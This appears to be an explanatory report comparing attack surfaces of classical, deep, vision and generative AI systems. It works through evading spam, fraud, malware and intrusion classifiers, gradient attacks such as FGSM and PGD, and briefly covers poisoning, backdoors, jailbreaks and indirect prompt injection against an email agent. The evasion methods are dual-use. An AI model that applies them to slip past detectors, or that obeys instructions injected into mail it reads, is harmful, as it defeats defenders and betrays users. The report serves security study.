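# How the attack surface differs across classical machine learning, deep learning, vision and generative AI systems

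## What is an attack surface, and what are the four kinds of system?

An attack surface is the set of places where an adversary can influence a system or learn from it. The term comes from general computer security. The *attack surface* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For a web shop, these include the login form, the payment page and the server's network ports. A machine learning system has these kinds of points and others, because its behaviour comes from examples as well as rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker who can alter the examples can change how the system behaves. Studying that behaviour may also reveal information about the examples.

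Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, described the attack surface as a pipeline. The system collects an input from a sensor or data store, processes it digitally, passes it through the model, and sends the output to a person or another system that acts on it. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, or earlier, during the collection of training data. Ordinary break-ins, such as stealing a model file from a badly protected server, belong to conventional security, so Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) leave them out of their catalogue of attacks on AI in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute.

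This report distinguishes four kinds of system. Classical machine learning includes logistic regression, support vector machines and tree ensembles, which usually work on features chosen by people. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which learn their own features from raw or lightly processed data. Vision systems analyse images or other sensor data, and they include the camera and the processing around the model. Generative systems, including large language models, produce content such as text, pictures or code.

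### Four example systems, from training data to output

A spam filter can be built on logistic regression. Its developer collects messages that people have marked as spam or wanted mail, and chooses features, such as the count of each word in a fixed vocabulary. Training assigns each word *j* a weight *w_j* and the filter a constant *b*. When a message arrives, the filter counts how often each word appears, *x_j*, computes *s = b + Σ w_j x_j*, and converts this sum into a probability of spam, *p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))*. With invented weights of +2 for "prize" and +1 for "urgent", and *b* = −1, a message containing each of these two words once and no other vocabulary words gets *s* = 2 and *p* ≈ 0.88, and the mail program moves it to the junk folder.

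The spammer writes every word of that message. If the provider retrains the filter on users' reports, the spammer can also open accounts and file reports, and can use the same accounts to see which test messages get through. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues wrote that attacks on systems that keep learning while in use were common in spam detection.

**A neural file classifier.** *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) introduced a neural network, later known as MalConv, that judges whether a Windows program is malicious from its raw bytes. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), the network takes up to 2 MB of a file, padding shorter files and truncating longer ones. It turns each byte into a short list of numbers learned in training. Then 128 filters pass over the file in separate windows of 500 bytes, roughly 4,000 windows for a full-length input.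 The network keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and a last layer converts these responses into a probability that the file is malicious. The network has no built-in definition of an instruction or a function. Newer designs, which *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reviews, replace the filters with transformers, the architecture behind language models, but still start from bytes.

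The training files come from strangers. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of more than 3.2 million files that had recently appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that runs uploads through about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. For 6,315 of the malicious files, no product raised an alarm at first, so labelling them on the first day would have taught the classifier that they were safe. A malware author can therefore influence this system in two ways, by shaping the file that the classifier will judge and by uploading files that may end up in the next training set.

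**A traffic-sign camera's** sensor captures light from a sign, software turns it into pixels, a neural network outputs "stop sign", and the car brakes. The training images may come from a public collection such as the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (2018) demonstrated attacks on a network for that benchmark. An outsider can rarely set the pixels directly, but anyone who can walk up to the sign can change what the camera sees without touching the car or its software. Anyone who maintains the public collection, or tampers with a copy of it, can influence the training.

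**An email assistant** is an agent, a language model connected to tools that let it take actions. One company trains the model on text gathered from a very large number of websites, then adjusts it using examples and ratings from people. Often a second company builds the assistant, adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see) and tools for searching, reading and sending mail. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the software joins the system prompt, the request and the text of the messages into one sequence, which the model continues. The model's output may include a command, such as a search, which the software carries out before feeding the result back to the model.

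*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, document AI 100-2 E2025), traces many weaknesses of such applications to this joining step. Data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, much as in SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Anyone who knows the user's address can write part of the model's input. Other outsiders include the owners of websites in the training data and the user, who may want something the developer has forbidden.

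### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four categories. An attack on *availability* keeps other people from using the system, for instance by making a spam filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as "benign" for a malicious file. An attack on *privacy* (called "confidentiality" in conventional security) extracts information about the training data, the model, or documents the model can access. *Misuse* means getting around the owner's restrictions on a generative system's output. It has no real counterpart in a spam filter, because the owner doesn't mind anyone seeing any of the filter's possible outputs.

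Capabilities vary more from system to system. The names below follow the NIST taxonomy, and the examples apply them to the four systems.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training samples | Report spam as wanted mail from many accounts |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Publish an altered sign-recognition network for others to download |
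| Testing data control | Change the inputs of the finished model | Rewrite parts of a malicious file before sending it |
| Source code control | Alter the learning code or a library it depends on | Slip a change into an open-source package that the classifier's developer uses |
| Resource control | Alter documents or web pages that a generative model takes in while running | Send an email that the assistant will read |
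| Query access | Submit inputs and observe the outputs | Send test messages to one's own mailbox |

An attacker may have only part of a capability. The NIST taxonomy has an entry, "label limit", for attackers who can add training samples but cannot choose their labels. A malware author who uploads files to VirusTotal is in roughly that position, because the antivirus products determine the label.

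A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most query it. Gray-box attackers fall in between, for example by knowing which features a classifier uses but not its weights. White-box attacks assume a lot of knowledge, but they are useful for testing a system against the worst case. They include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind. The categories can overlap in practice. Joyce and colleagues released their feature format and 14 finished classifiers, so anyone can practise with full knowledge on a public model and then try the result on a commercial product. An attack built on one model is said to transfer if it also works on another.

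With these terms the main families of attack are short to define:

- *Evasion* changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The altered input is an adversarial example.
- *Poisoning* corrupts the training data or the model so that the trained system misbehaves. A backdoor is the variety in which the misbehaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
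- *Privacy attacks* draw out information. Membership inference finds out whether a given record was in the training data, training-data extraction gets a generative model to reproduce what it learned from, and model extraction recovers the parameters or a working copy of the model through queries.
- *Prompting attacks* work through the text given to a generative model. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce what its developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, and the injection is indirect when the text arrives in material that the model reads for someone else.

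Researchers don't agree on how to use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". Kiribuchi and colleagues class jailbreaks under prompt injection because they take "prompt injection" to name the mechanism and "jailbreak" the result. Separating them is useful in practice because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection.

### How the four kinds overlap

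"Classical" and "deep" refer to techniques, "vision" to a kind of input, and "generative" to a kind of output, so several of these labels can apply to one system. Most vision systems today, including the traffic-sign camera, are neural networks. Large language models are also neural networks, and one that accepts photographs is a deep learning, vision and generative system at once.

Two kinds of system can do the same job. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) compares MalConv, a neural network, with a detector made of boosted decision trees and trained on the same data. The trees use features chosen by people, such as the functions that a program imports from libraries. In the newer version by Joyce and colleagues, each file becomes a list of 2,568 numbers, and the tree model catches 94.48% of malicious files at a false-alarm rate of 1%.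 To evade either detector, a malware author must alter the file so that it still runs. A neural network's score changes smoothly with its internal numbers, so an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which changes would lower the score. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so that calculation doesn't work on it.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues instead uses two classes, predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, and generative AI, which produces content. The spam filter, the file classifier and the camera are predictive, and the email assistant is generative. Vassilev and colleagues describe the predictive taxonomy as independent of the type of data. Its terms do apply across data types, since "evasion" means the same thing for a photograph and a program file, but their own account shows that the difficulty of an attack depends on the data. Pixel values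 vary almost continuously, so an attacker can make small changes to them in a calculated direction, while text comes in separate units and has to keep its meaning. Methods designed for images tend to produce inputs that could not exist when applied to network traffic or program files.

The two classes also overlap, because a generative model can do predictive work, such as judging whether a review is favourable. A language model used as a spam filter is predictive in purpose, but the text of a spam message could also act as an instruction to it.

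Kiribuchi and colleagues object to the NIST scheme on other grounds. It sorts attacks by system type and then by the attacker's objective, so the same attack can appear several times. Model poisoning, for example, has three identifiers. They instead sort attacks by technique into eleven types, and list the data and models on which researchers have demonstrated each type. They warn that this list records experiments, not the limits of each attack, so a model's absence from it doesn't show that the model is safe.

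Each of these divisions is valid, but they are useful for different things. Sorting systems by technique, as classical or deep, draws attention to who chose the features and what the mathematics reveals, but leaves out the street in front of the camera. The label "vision" includes the street, but it also suggests that the model is different, which it may not be, since the sign reader and the file classifier can both be convolutional networks. Separating predictive from generative systems highlights forbidden outputs and instructions hidden in data. However, it groups a spam filter with a car's camera, even though their attackers have almost nothing in common.

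### Four questions for comparing them

Since no single label settles what an attacker can do, a comparison needs questions that apply to any system, whatever its label.

The systems also differ in who supplies their inputs. Spammers and malware authors write the whole input. Someone who tampers with a road sign controls only a patch of the scene, while weather, distance and angle determine the rest. The assistant's input mixes text from its developer, its user and strangers, and nothing reliably marks which text came from whom.

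*What limits a change to the inputs?* Much research on images sets a perturbation budget, written ε, so that no pixel may move by more than, say, 8/255 of its range. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that such limits rarely match a real security problem. They distinguished five situations, from tightest to loosest:

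1. The change must be undetectable to a person.
2. The change may be visible, but the content must survive.
3. The input may be anything that does not look suspicious.
4. The input may be anything that carries a required payload.
5. The input may be anything at all.

Their example of the second situation is a pirated broadcast of a boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen to escape an automatic copyright check, and viewers will tolerate the result. Malware belongs to the fourth situation because it has to keep its function. Jailbreaks belong to the fifth because, as *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains, a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt looked like, whereas making a classifier label a cat as a dog is only interesting if the picture still looks like a cat. The budget ε is therefore meaningless for jailbreaks, as are many of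 the methods researchers built to measure and prove robustness.

The four systems differ in what their output can cause. If the spam filter is wrong, one message goes into the wrong folder, where a person can still find it. If the file classifier is wrong, it may let a program run. The camera's output can move a car before anyone has checked that output. The consequences of the assistant's output depend less on the model than on its tools, so a model that is a minor risk when it can only summarise becomes a serious one when it can also send mail.

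*Who supplies the training data?* It may come from a provider's own users, uploads to a public scanning service, a downloaded set of photographs, or much of the open web. These datasets differ in size and in how well their contents are known. In a collection of labelled photographs, each item is distinct and researchers know what the collection contains. With language models, as Rando and colleagues point out, the same passage may occur in many places, and developers rarely publish the contents of the training data. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether someone has tampered with the data, or even what it would mean for a particular document to be "in" it.

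## How do attackers get past spam, fraud and malware classifiers?

Evasion is easiest to follow in a linear model, where each feature moves the score by a fixed amount. The example spam filter here uses the invented weights below and a constant *b* of −1, and it flags any message that scores above 0.

| Word | free | prize | meeting | invoice | regards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

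A message whose only listed words are "free" and "prize" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, and the filter flags it. The spammer then adds a closing line containing "meeting", "invoice" and "regards". These words lower the score in turn to 1.3, 0.5 and −0.1, so the message reaches the inbox with its offer unchanged.

This takes little effort because a word's weight doesn't depend on context. The same three words lower any message's score by 2.6, so the spammer can reuse one closing line on every message that scores up to 2.6. If the filter counts repeated words, the spammer can instead write "meeting" three times, which lowers a score of 2.5 to −1.1.

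A spammer can probe a filter without knowing its weights. With a test account, they can send a message that the filter only just flags, add one word, and see which folder it lands in. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes an early method by Nelson and colleagues that does this systematically. It moves away from the malicious input in chosen directions and repeatedly halves the distance to find the point where the classifier's answer changes. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues try to make such probing harder by training many classifiers on different subsets of the features and answering each query with a random selection of those classifiers, though they tested this only on synthetic data.

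Research on evading classifiers is older than the interest in neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples for linear spam filters to work in the mid-2000s by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. When the boundary is curved, a word that lowers one message's score may raise another's, so a fixed list of harmless words is no longer enough. Biggio and colleagues computed the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature, and used it to push the score as low as possible. Their method needs a copy of the model and a score that changes smoothly, and it also works on neural networks.

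### Why decision trees are different

Many fraud and malware detectors use ensembles of decision trees, whose scores don't change smoothly. Each tree compares features with thresholds and ends at a leaf that holds a fixed number. Suppose a very small fraud model gives a score of 0.8 to payments above 900 euros from accounts less than 30 days old, and 0.1 to everything else. Payments of 949, 950 and 951 euros from a new account all score 0.8, so the gradient is zero and an attacker can't use it to tell whether to raise or lower the amount. At 900 euros, the score drops to 0.1. A fraudster who guesses that large payments look suspicious can split a 950-euro payment into two of 475. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues use this kind of splitting as their example of evasion in finance.

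Real ensembles combine hundreds of trees, and their thresholds can produce unintended jumps in the output. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for places where the output flips and then flips back as a single feature rises. In their illustration, a university's model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They found such glitches in almost every published tree model they examined. In a breast-cancer model they trained themselves, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and rose again within a tiny range of one measurement, which three oncologists confirmed was an anomaly.

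Chandra and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble contains a glitch is NP-complete, meaning the problem is believed to have no fast general solution. Even so, standard optimisation software usually finished within about an hour and a half for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees. An attacker with a copy of the model can use similar tools, since Kantchelian and colleagues had already formulated the search for the smallest input change that evades a tree ensemble as an optimisation problem.

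In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) showed how much the choice of method matters for an attacker who can only query the model. They attacked two kinds of tree ensemble, XGBoost and random forests, on four security datasets. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, while a random forest averages trees trained separately. One dataset held 10,000 examples, half of them phishing, each described by 48 features of the web address and page. Another, UNSW-NB15, described network traffic.

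The attacker could move each feature by up to ε, which ranged from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. To sum up the damage in one number, Rajhans and Khawarev averaged the model's accuracy over that range:

*RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε*, with the integral running from 0 to *ε_max*.

A robustness index (RI) of 1 would mean that the model made no errors at any budget.

Researchers compared three attacks. ZOO makes a small change to one feature at a time and estimates a gradient from how the model's score changes. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. HopSkipJump uses only the model's final label to search for the boundary between the classes.

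| Model and data | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Random forest, phishing | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost, network traffic | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Random forest, network traffic | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

On the phishing data, ZOO barely affected XGBoost. Most of its small input changes crossed none of the model's thresholds and so left the output unchanged. The estimated gradient was therefore close to zero, and the direction of attack was practically random. Square Attack, which uses random search, lowered the index to 0.362, so a tester who used only ZOO would have wrongly judged the model robust. ZOO was allowed more queries than Square Attack (980 against 150 for each value of ε), and raising its number of steps from 20 to 200 made no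 difference.

The table comes from single runs on 300 test examples, or 120 for HopSkipJump. This is less of a concern because Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the main comparison with five random seeds, and on the phishing data the gap between ZOO and Square Attack averaged 0.575 with a standard deviation of 0.029. A more serious limit is that they never checked whether the altered inputs could exist. Their attacks changed every feature independently, including yes-or-no features, which have no intermediate values on a real page. The figure of 0.362 is therefore good evidence about how to test trees, but it doesn't measure how often a real phishing site would get through.

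Rajhans and Khawarev also tried to harden the models by adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training set. They used Square Attack to generate one attacked example for every four original examples. XGBoost's index on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755 (the starting figure differs slightly from the table), with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The random forest's index on the network data rose only from 0.184 to 0.340, and on the phishing data it fell from 0.769 to 0.720. Since these figures come from the same attack that produced the training examples, an attacker who adapts to the defence might do better.

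They also found that ZOO's changes considerably shifted the share of XGBoost's score credited to each feature, even when the verdict stayed the same. Analysts often rely on these shares to explain a verdict, so an attack that fails to fool the classifier may still lead them to investigate the wrong feature.

### Numbers and the things they describe

Rajhans and Khawarev worked in *feature space*, changing the list of numbers that the model receives. A real attacker usually has to work in *problem space*, changing the email, program or loan application from which the system computes those numbers. The difference is small for a spam filter that counts words, because an attacker can raise the count for "meeting" by writing the word. Phishing is similar, since the attacker builds the page and controls most of what the classifier measures.

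Evading a malware classifier is harder, but still possible. Even an attacker who knows that a file would pass if three of its features had different values must find an edit that produces those values, and the edit will usually change other features too, perhaps in the wrong direction. The program must also still work. Its author can add a reference to a library function that it never uses but can't remove one that it needs, so a feature may be easy to switch on but impossible to switch off. Pierazzi and colleagues formalised this problem and, according to Vassilev and colleagues, went on to build Android malware that satisfied the constraints.

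In finance, many of the numbers come from records that the customer doesn't control. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) lists self-reported income, repayment amounts, transaction frequency and device data among the fields a fraudster can often change, and date of birth and account age among those that stay fixed. The fields also have to be consistent with one another. An applicant with a monthly income of 5,000 and debt payments of 1,500 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30. To lower it to 0.20, the applicant must claim an income of 7,500 or hide 500 of the payments, and either change affects other fields that the lender may check.

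Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, built such rules into their attack. One of their datasets, LCLD, contains credit applications with 28 features and nine constraints linking them. The attack first uses gradients to alter an application, adding a penalty that grows as the application breaks each constraint. After every step, it repairs the application so that the fields agree again. If this fails, a genetic search works on a population of altered applications, selecting for those that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the constraints.

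Djilani and colleagues focused mainly on tabular foundation models, a new kind of system for data in rows and columns. Developers train such a model in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. A lender then gives it up to 10,000 past applications with their outcomes, known as the context, and the model judges a new application by comparing it with these, without further training. The researchers tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and compared them with models trained on the credit data itself. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and its context. Accuracy here means the share of cases in the attacked class that the model still labelled correctly.

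| Model on credit data | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7% | 9.0% | 41.2% |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6% | 10.2% | 39.6% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 13.4% |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 70.2% | 5.6% | 69.9% |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | not tested |
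| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | not tested |

TabPFNv2 scored 8.5% under attack according to the paper's introduction, but 9.0% according to its table of results. Either way, the foundation models did far worse than STG, the best of the specialised models at 52.6%. But STG was an exception, as XGBoost did about as badly as the foundation models and two of the neural networks did worse.

Hardening completely changed the order, so a model's robustness beforehand was a poor guide to its robustness afterwards. For the foundation models, Djilani and colleagues left the weights alone and replaced examples in the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. This raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under attack to 41.2% and slightly improved its accuracy without an attack, whereas adjusting its weights in the usual way reached only 12.0% under attack. The choice of attack during hardening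 also mattered. Examples from the gradient stage alone brought TabPFNv2 to just 14.7%. Ordinary adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN but reduced STG's accuracy without an attack to 16.7%. (The introduction gives the hardened STG 81.5% under attack, which conflicts with the table.)

The study also shows that having no gradient gives trees little protection. The gradient stage can't run on a tree, so Djilani and colleagues attacked the trees directly with the genetic search alone, which reduced the random forest to 27.5% accuracy. Applications altered to fool VIME, a neural network trained on the same data, reduced the forest's accuracy to 6.5% and XGBoost's to 10.2%. An attacker can therefore work out the alterations on a neural network and use them against trees.

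This kind of transfer depends on what data the attacker has. An attack on TabPFNv2 left it with 9.2% when the attacker's copy used the same context, but with 32.6% when the attacker had a different sample of credit data and 46.0% when they had only a tenth of the context. Borrowers don't normally have thousands of a lender's past decisions to practise on, though an insider or an organised fraud ring might. An altered application would also have to pass any document checks the lender makes, which the study doesn't model.

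### Can attackers evade network intrusion detectors?

Researchers disagree most openly about how practical it is to evade network intrusion detectors, which watch an organisation's traffic and alert its staff to signs of an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that an outsider can't edit the detector's features directly. The attacker has to change packets instead, which requires knowing which features the detector computes and how it processes them. The attacker can't control some features, such as the number and timing of the packets that the victim's machine sends back. Others constrain each other, because a connection can't last longer while all the gaps between its packets get shorter. If the attacker falsifies a length field to change a feature, the receiving computer discards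 the packet.

Probing is also difficult because the detector reports to the security team, so a sender doesn't learn whether a test message raised an alarm. Some studies assume that the attacker can read the alerts, but elShehaby and Matrawy argue that anyone with that much access could get through by trial and error and wouldn't need gradients. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) supports part of this argument, noting that attacks in feature space often assume that the altered numbers correspond to traffic that could exist, which may not be true.

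After reviewing work published since 2022, elShehaby and Matrawy picked out three approaches as the most practical, and they object to all of them:

- Apruzzese and colleagues had infected machines add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, with no knowledge of the detector. The traffic stays valid, but blind changes can also make it easier to detect.
- *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) infers the detector's behaviour from indirect signs such as response times, processor load and dropped packets. These also vary with ordinary network conditions, and long observation gives defenders more time to notice the intruder.
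- Debicha and colleagues trained a substitute model and used it to adjust the duration, packet count and byte count of botnet traffic. Their attacker has half of the target's training data, which an outsider would hardly ever obtain.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested what happens when the owner keeps retraining the detector. They trained two neural networks and a support vector machine on a public traffic dataset from 2018 and attacked them using exact gradients. Accuracy fell sharply on the day of the attack. One day later, after retraining on newer data that contained no adversarial examples, attacks based on the old gradients left all three models with more than 90% accuracy, and the same was true a day after that.

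The result is encouraging for defenders, but it covers only three days and an attacker who never updates the attack. In effect, it measures how well an attack transfers from one day's model to the next. In Djilani and colleagues' credit data, some attacks transferred between different kinds of models. Retraining probably helps to the extent that it moves the decision boundary, which would vary between networks. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that an update can leave an adversarial example effective or make a previously safe input vulnerable.

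In another paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), the same two researchers tested about 2,200 neural network configurations. Shallower networks with fewer input features generally resisted gradient attacks better, although going below 30 features did not always help. To test the design under assumptions that favor the attacker, they gave the attacker full access to the model's gradients, which they describe as highly unrealistic in real deployments.

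Other researchers report attacks that meet several of the sceptics' conditions. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes NetMasquerade, which learns the patterns of ordinary traffic and then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to find small changes that make attack packets resemble it. It needs only the detector's decisions, not its gradients or confidence scores. The prototype altered about 4,239 packets a second and evaded several detectors, including ones hardened against earlier attacks. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) also produced valid traffic that evaded a detector, on networks of connected devices, while preserving the logic of the original attack. The paper also adds a detection layer, independent of the main model, which caught most of that traffic. *Categorical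 Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) surveys earlier research and concludes that attackers can still evade detection in practice despite the limits on what they can change.

These studies provide better evidence against the objection that altered traffic would be invalid than against the one about feedback. NetMasquerade still needs feedback on the detector's decisions, and whether an attacker can get it depends on how the owner uses the detector. If the detector only shows alerts to an analyst, an outsider sees nothing, and the sceptics have the stronger case. If it blocks suspicious connections automatically, each failed connection gives the attacker some information, though connections can also fail for other reasons.

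## What does a neural network give the attacker?

An attacker with a copy of a neural network can use backpropagation, the procedure used to train it, to find how the network's error changes with each number in the input. During training, a developer measures the error on an example with a loss *L*, and backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how *L* changes with each weight. The attacker holds the weights fixed and continues back to the input *x*. The result is a gradient, a list with one slope for each number in the input. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 slopes, one for each colour value of each pixel, and finding them takes about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions.

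Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned these slopes into an attack that takes a single step. Write *g_i* for the slope at input *i* and *δ_i* for the change the attacker makes there. For small changes, the loss nearly follows a straight line:

*L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ g_i δ_i*

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while keeping every *δ_i* between −ε and +ε. The terms don't affect one another, so the attacker can choose each change separately: +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, in which ∇_x L stands for the whole list of slopes:

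*x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)*

The loss then rises by about ε Σ|*g_i*|. For example, if three inputs have slopes of 0.30, −0.02 and 0.10, and ε is 0.03, the attacker changes them by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, and the loss rises by about 0.03 × 0.42 = 0.0126. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label instead and steps in the direction that lowers it.

A straight line is a good guide only near the starting point, because the slopes change as the input moves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore relied on a repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD):

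1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the slopes at the current point and move every input by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any input that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget. This is the projection, written Π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then try again from other random starting points.

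The update is *x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(x^t)))*. For example, suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.500, the budget is 0.031 and the step α is 0.010. If the pixel starts at its original value and the slope stays positive, three steps bring it to 0.530. A fourth would bring it to 0.540, which is over budget, so the projection Π moves it back to 0.531. If the slope changes sign along the way, the pixel's value starts moving in the opposite direction, which can't happen in a single step.

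The search could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses for each image were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other attack using only slopes would do much better. This is experimental evidence rather than proof, but it helps explain why PGD became a standard test.

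### Why the number of inputs matters

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of such small changes to their effects adding up across inputs. In a linear model, changing each of *n* inputs by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with *n* even though the limit on each input's change stays the same. Random noise is much weaker because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about ε*m*√*n* if the weights are equal in size.

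The first two columns of figures below use a weight of 0.01 for every input and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Inputs | Aligned change, weights of 0.01 | Random signs, weights of 0.01 | Aligned change, weights of 1/√*n* | Random signs, weights of 1/√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.03 |

An attacker limited to tiny changes can do almost nothing to a model with 20 inputs, but the same tiny changes can overwhelm the score when there are as many inputs as a photograph has. This can happen without a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and their attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. A classical model that works on raw pixels therefore has this weakness too, while a spam filter with a short vocabulary gives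 the attacker few small changes to add up.

The calculation with fixed weights exaggerates the effect of input size, though. Developers usually start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, so that its output stays in a similar range. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) took this into account in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. If a typical weight is about 1/√*n*, the aligned shift grows with √*n* instead of *n*, as in the table's last two columns. Going from 20 inputs to 150,528 then multiplies the shift by about 87 instead of 7,500. For the larger input, the aligned change is still 388 times as strong as random noise under either assumption about the weights.

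Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √*n* growth for untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments it persisted after training, but increasingly strong penalties on large gradients reduced it and eventually removed it. They attributed the growth to the networks rather than the images, because a higher-resolution photograph should make an object easier to recognise.

### Do the changes carry real information?

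In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed the vulnerability more to the data. They argued that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that do predict the label, although people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. They called these patterns non-robust features. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using them.

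To test this, they slightly altered each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a network assigned it to another class. They then labelled the picture with that class, so a photograph that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

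The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly when the researchers had chosen the wrong classes at random. In a harder version, they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The small alterations must therefore have contained information that also holds for ordinary photographs.

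This is compatible with the explanation based on the number of inputs, which covers how small changes add up but not why the network is sensitive to those particular changes. The two accounts differ more on the remedy. If steep slopes make the network vulnerable, a developer might flatten them with little loss of accuracy, but if the cause is useful patterns, making the network ignore them may also make it less accurate.

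Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also looked for "bugs", adversarial examples that exploit a quirk of one trained network. They tested each successful attack on four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful examples barely changed the other networks' output, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs thus seem to matter mainly when the budget is very small, so a defence that removes them may do well in a test with a small budget and fail with a larger one.

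*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a newer explanation, based on the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to overlap. The overlap normally does little harm because few concepts are active at once. But an attacker can activate many of them slightly, and their small effects on one target concept add up, much as the pixels' effects do in the linear model. In a toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more overlap made attacks stronger, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. For a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could show only that training against attacks reduced the overlap, and only indirectly. They say the field has no consensus on what causes adversarial examples.

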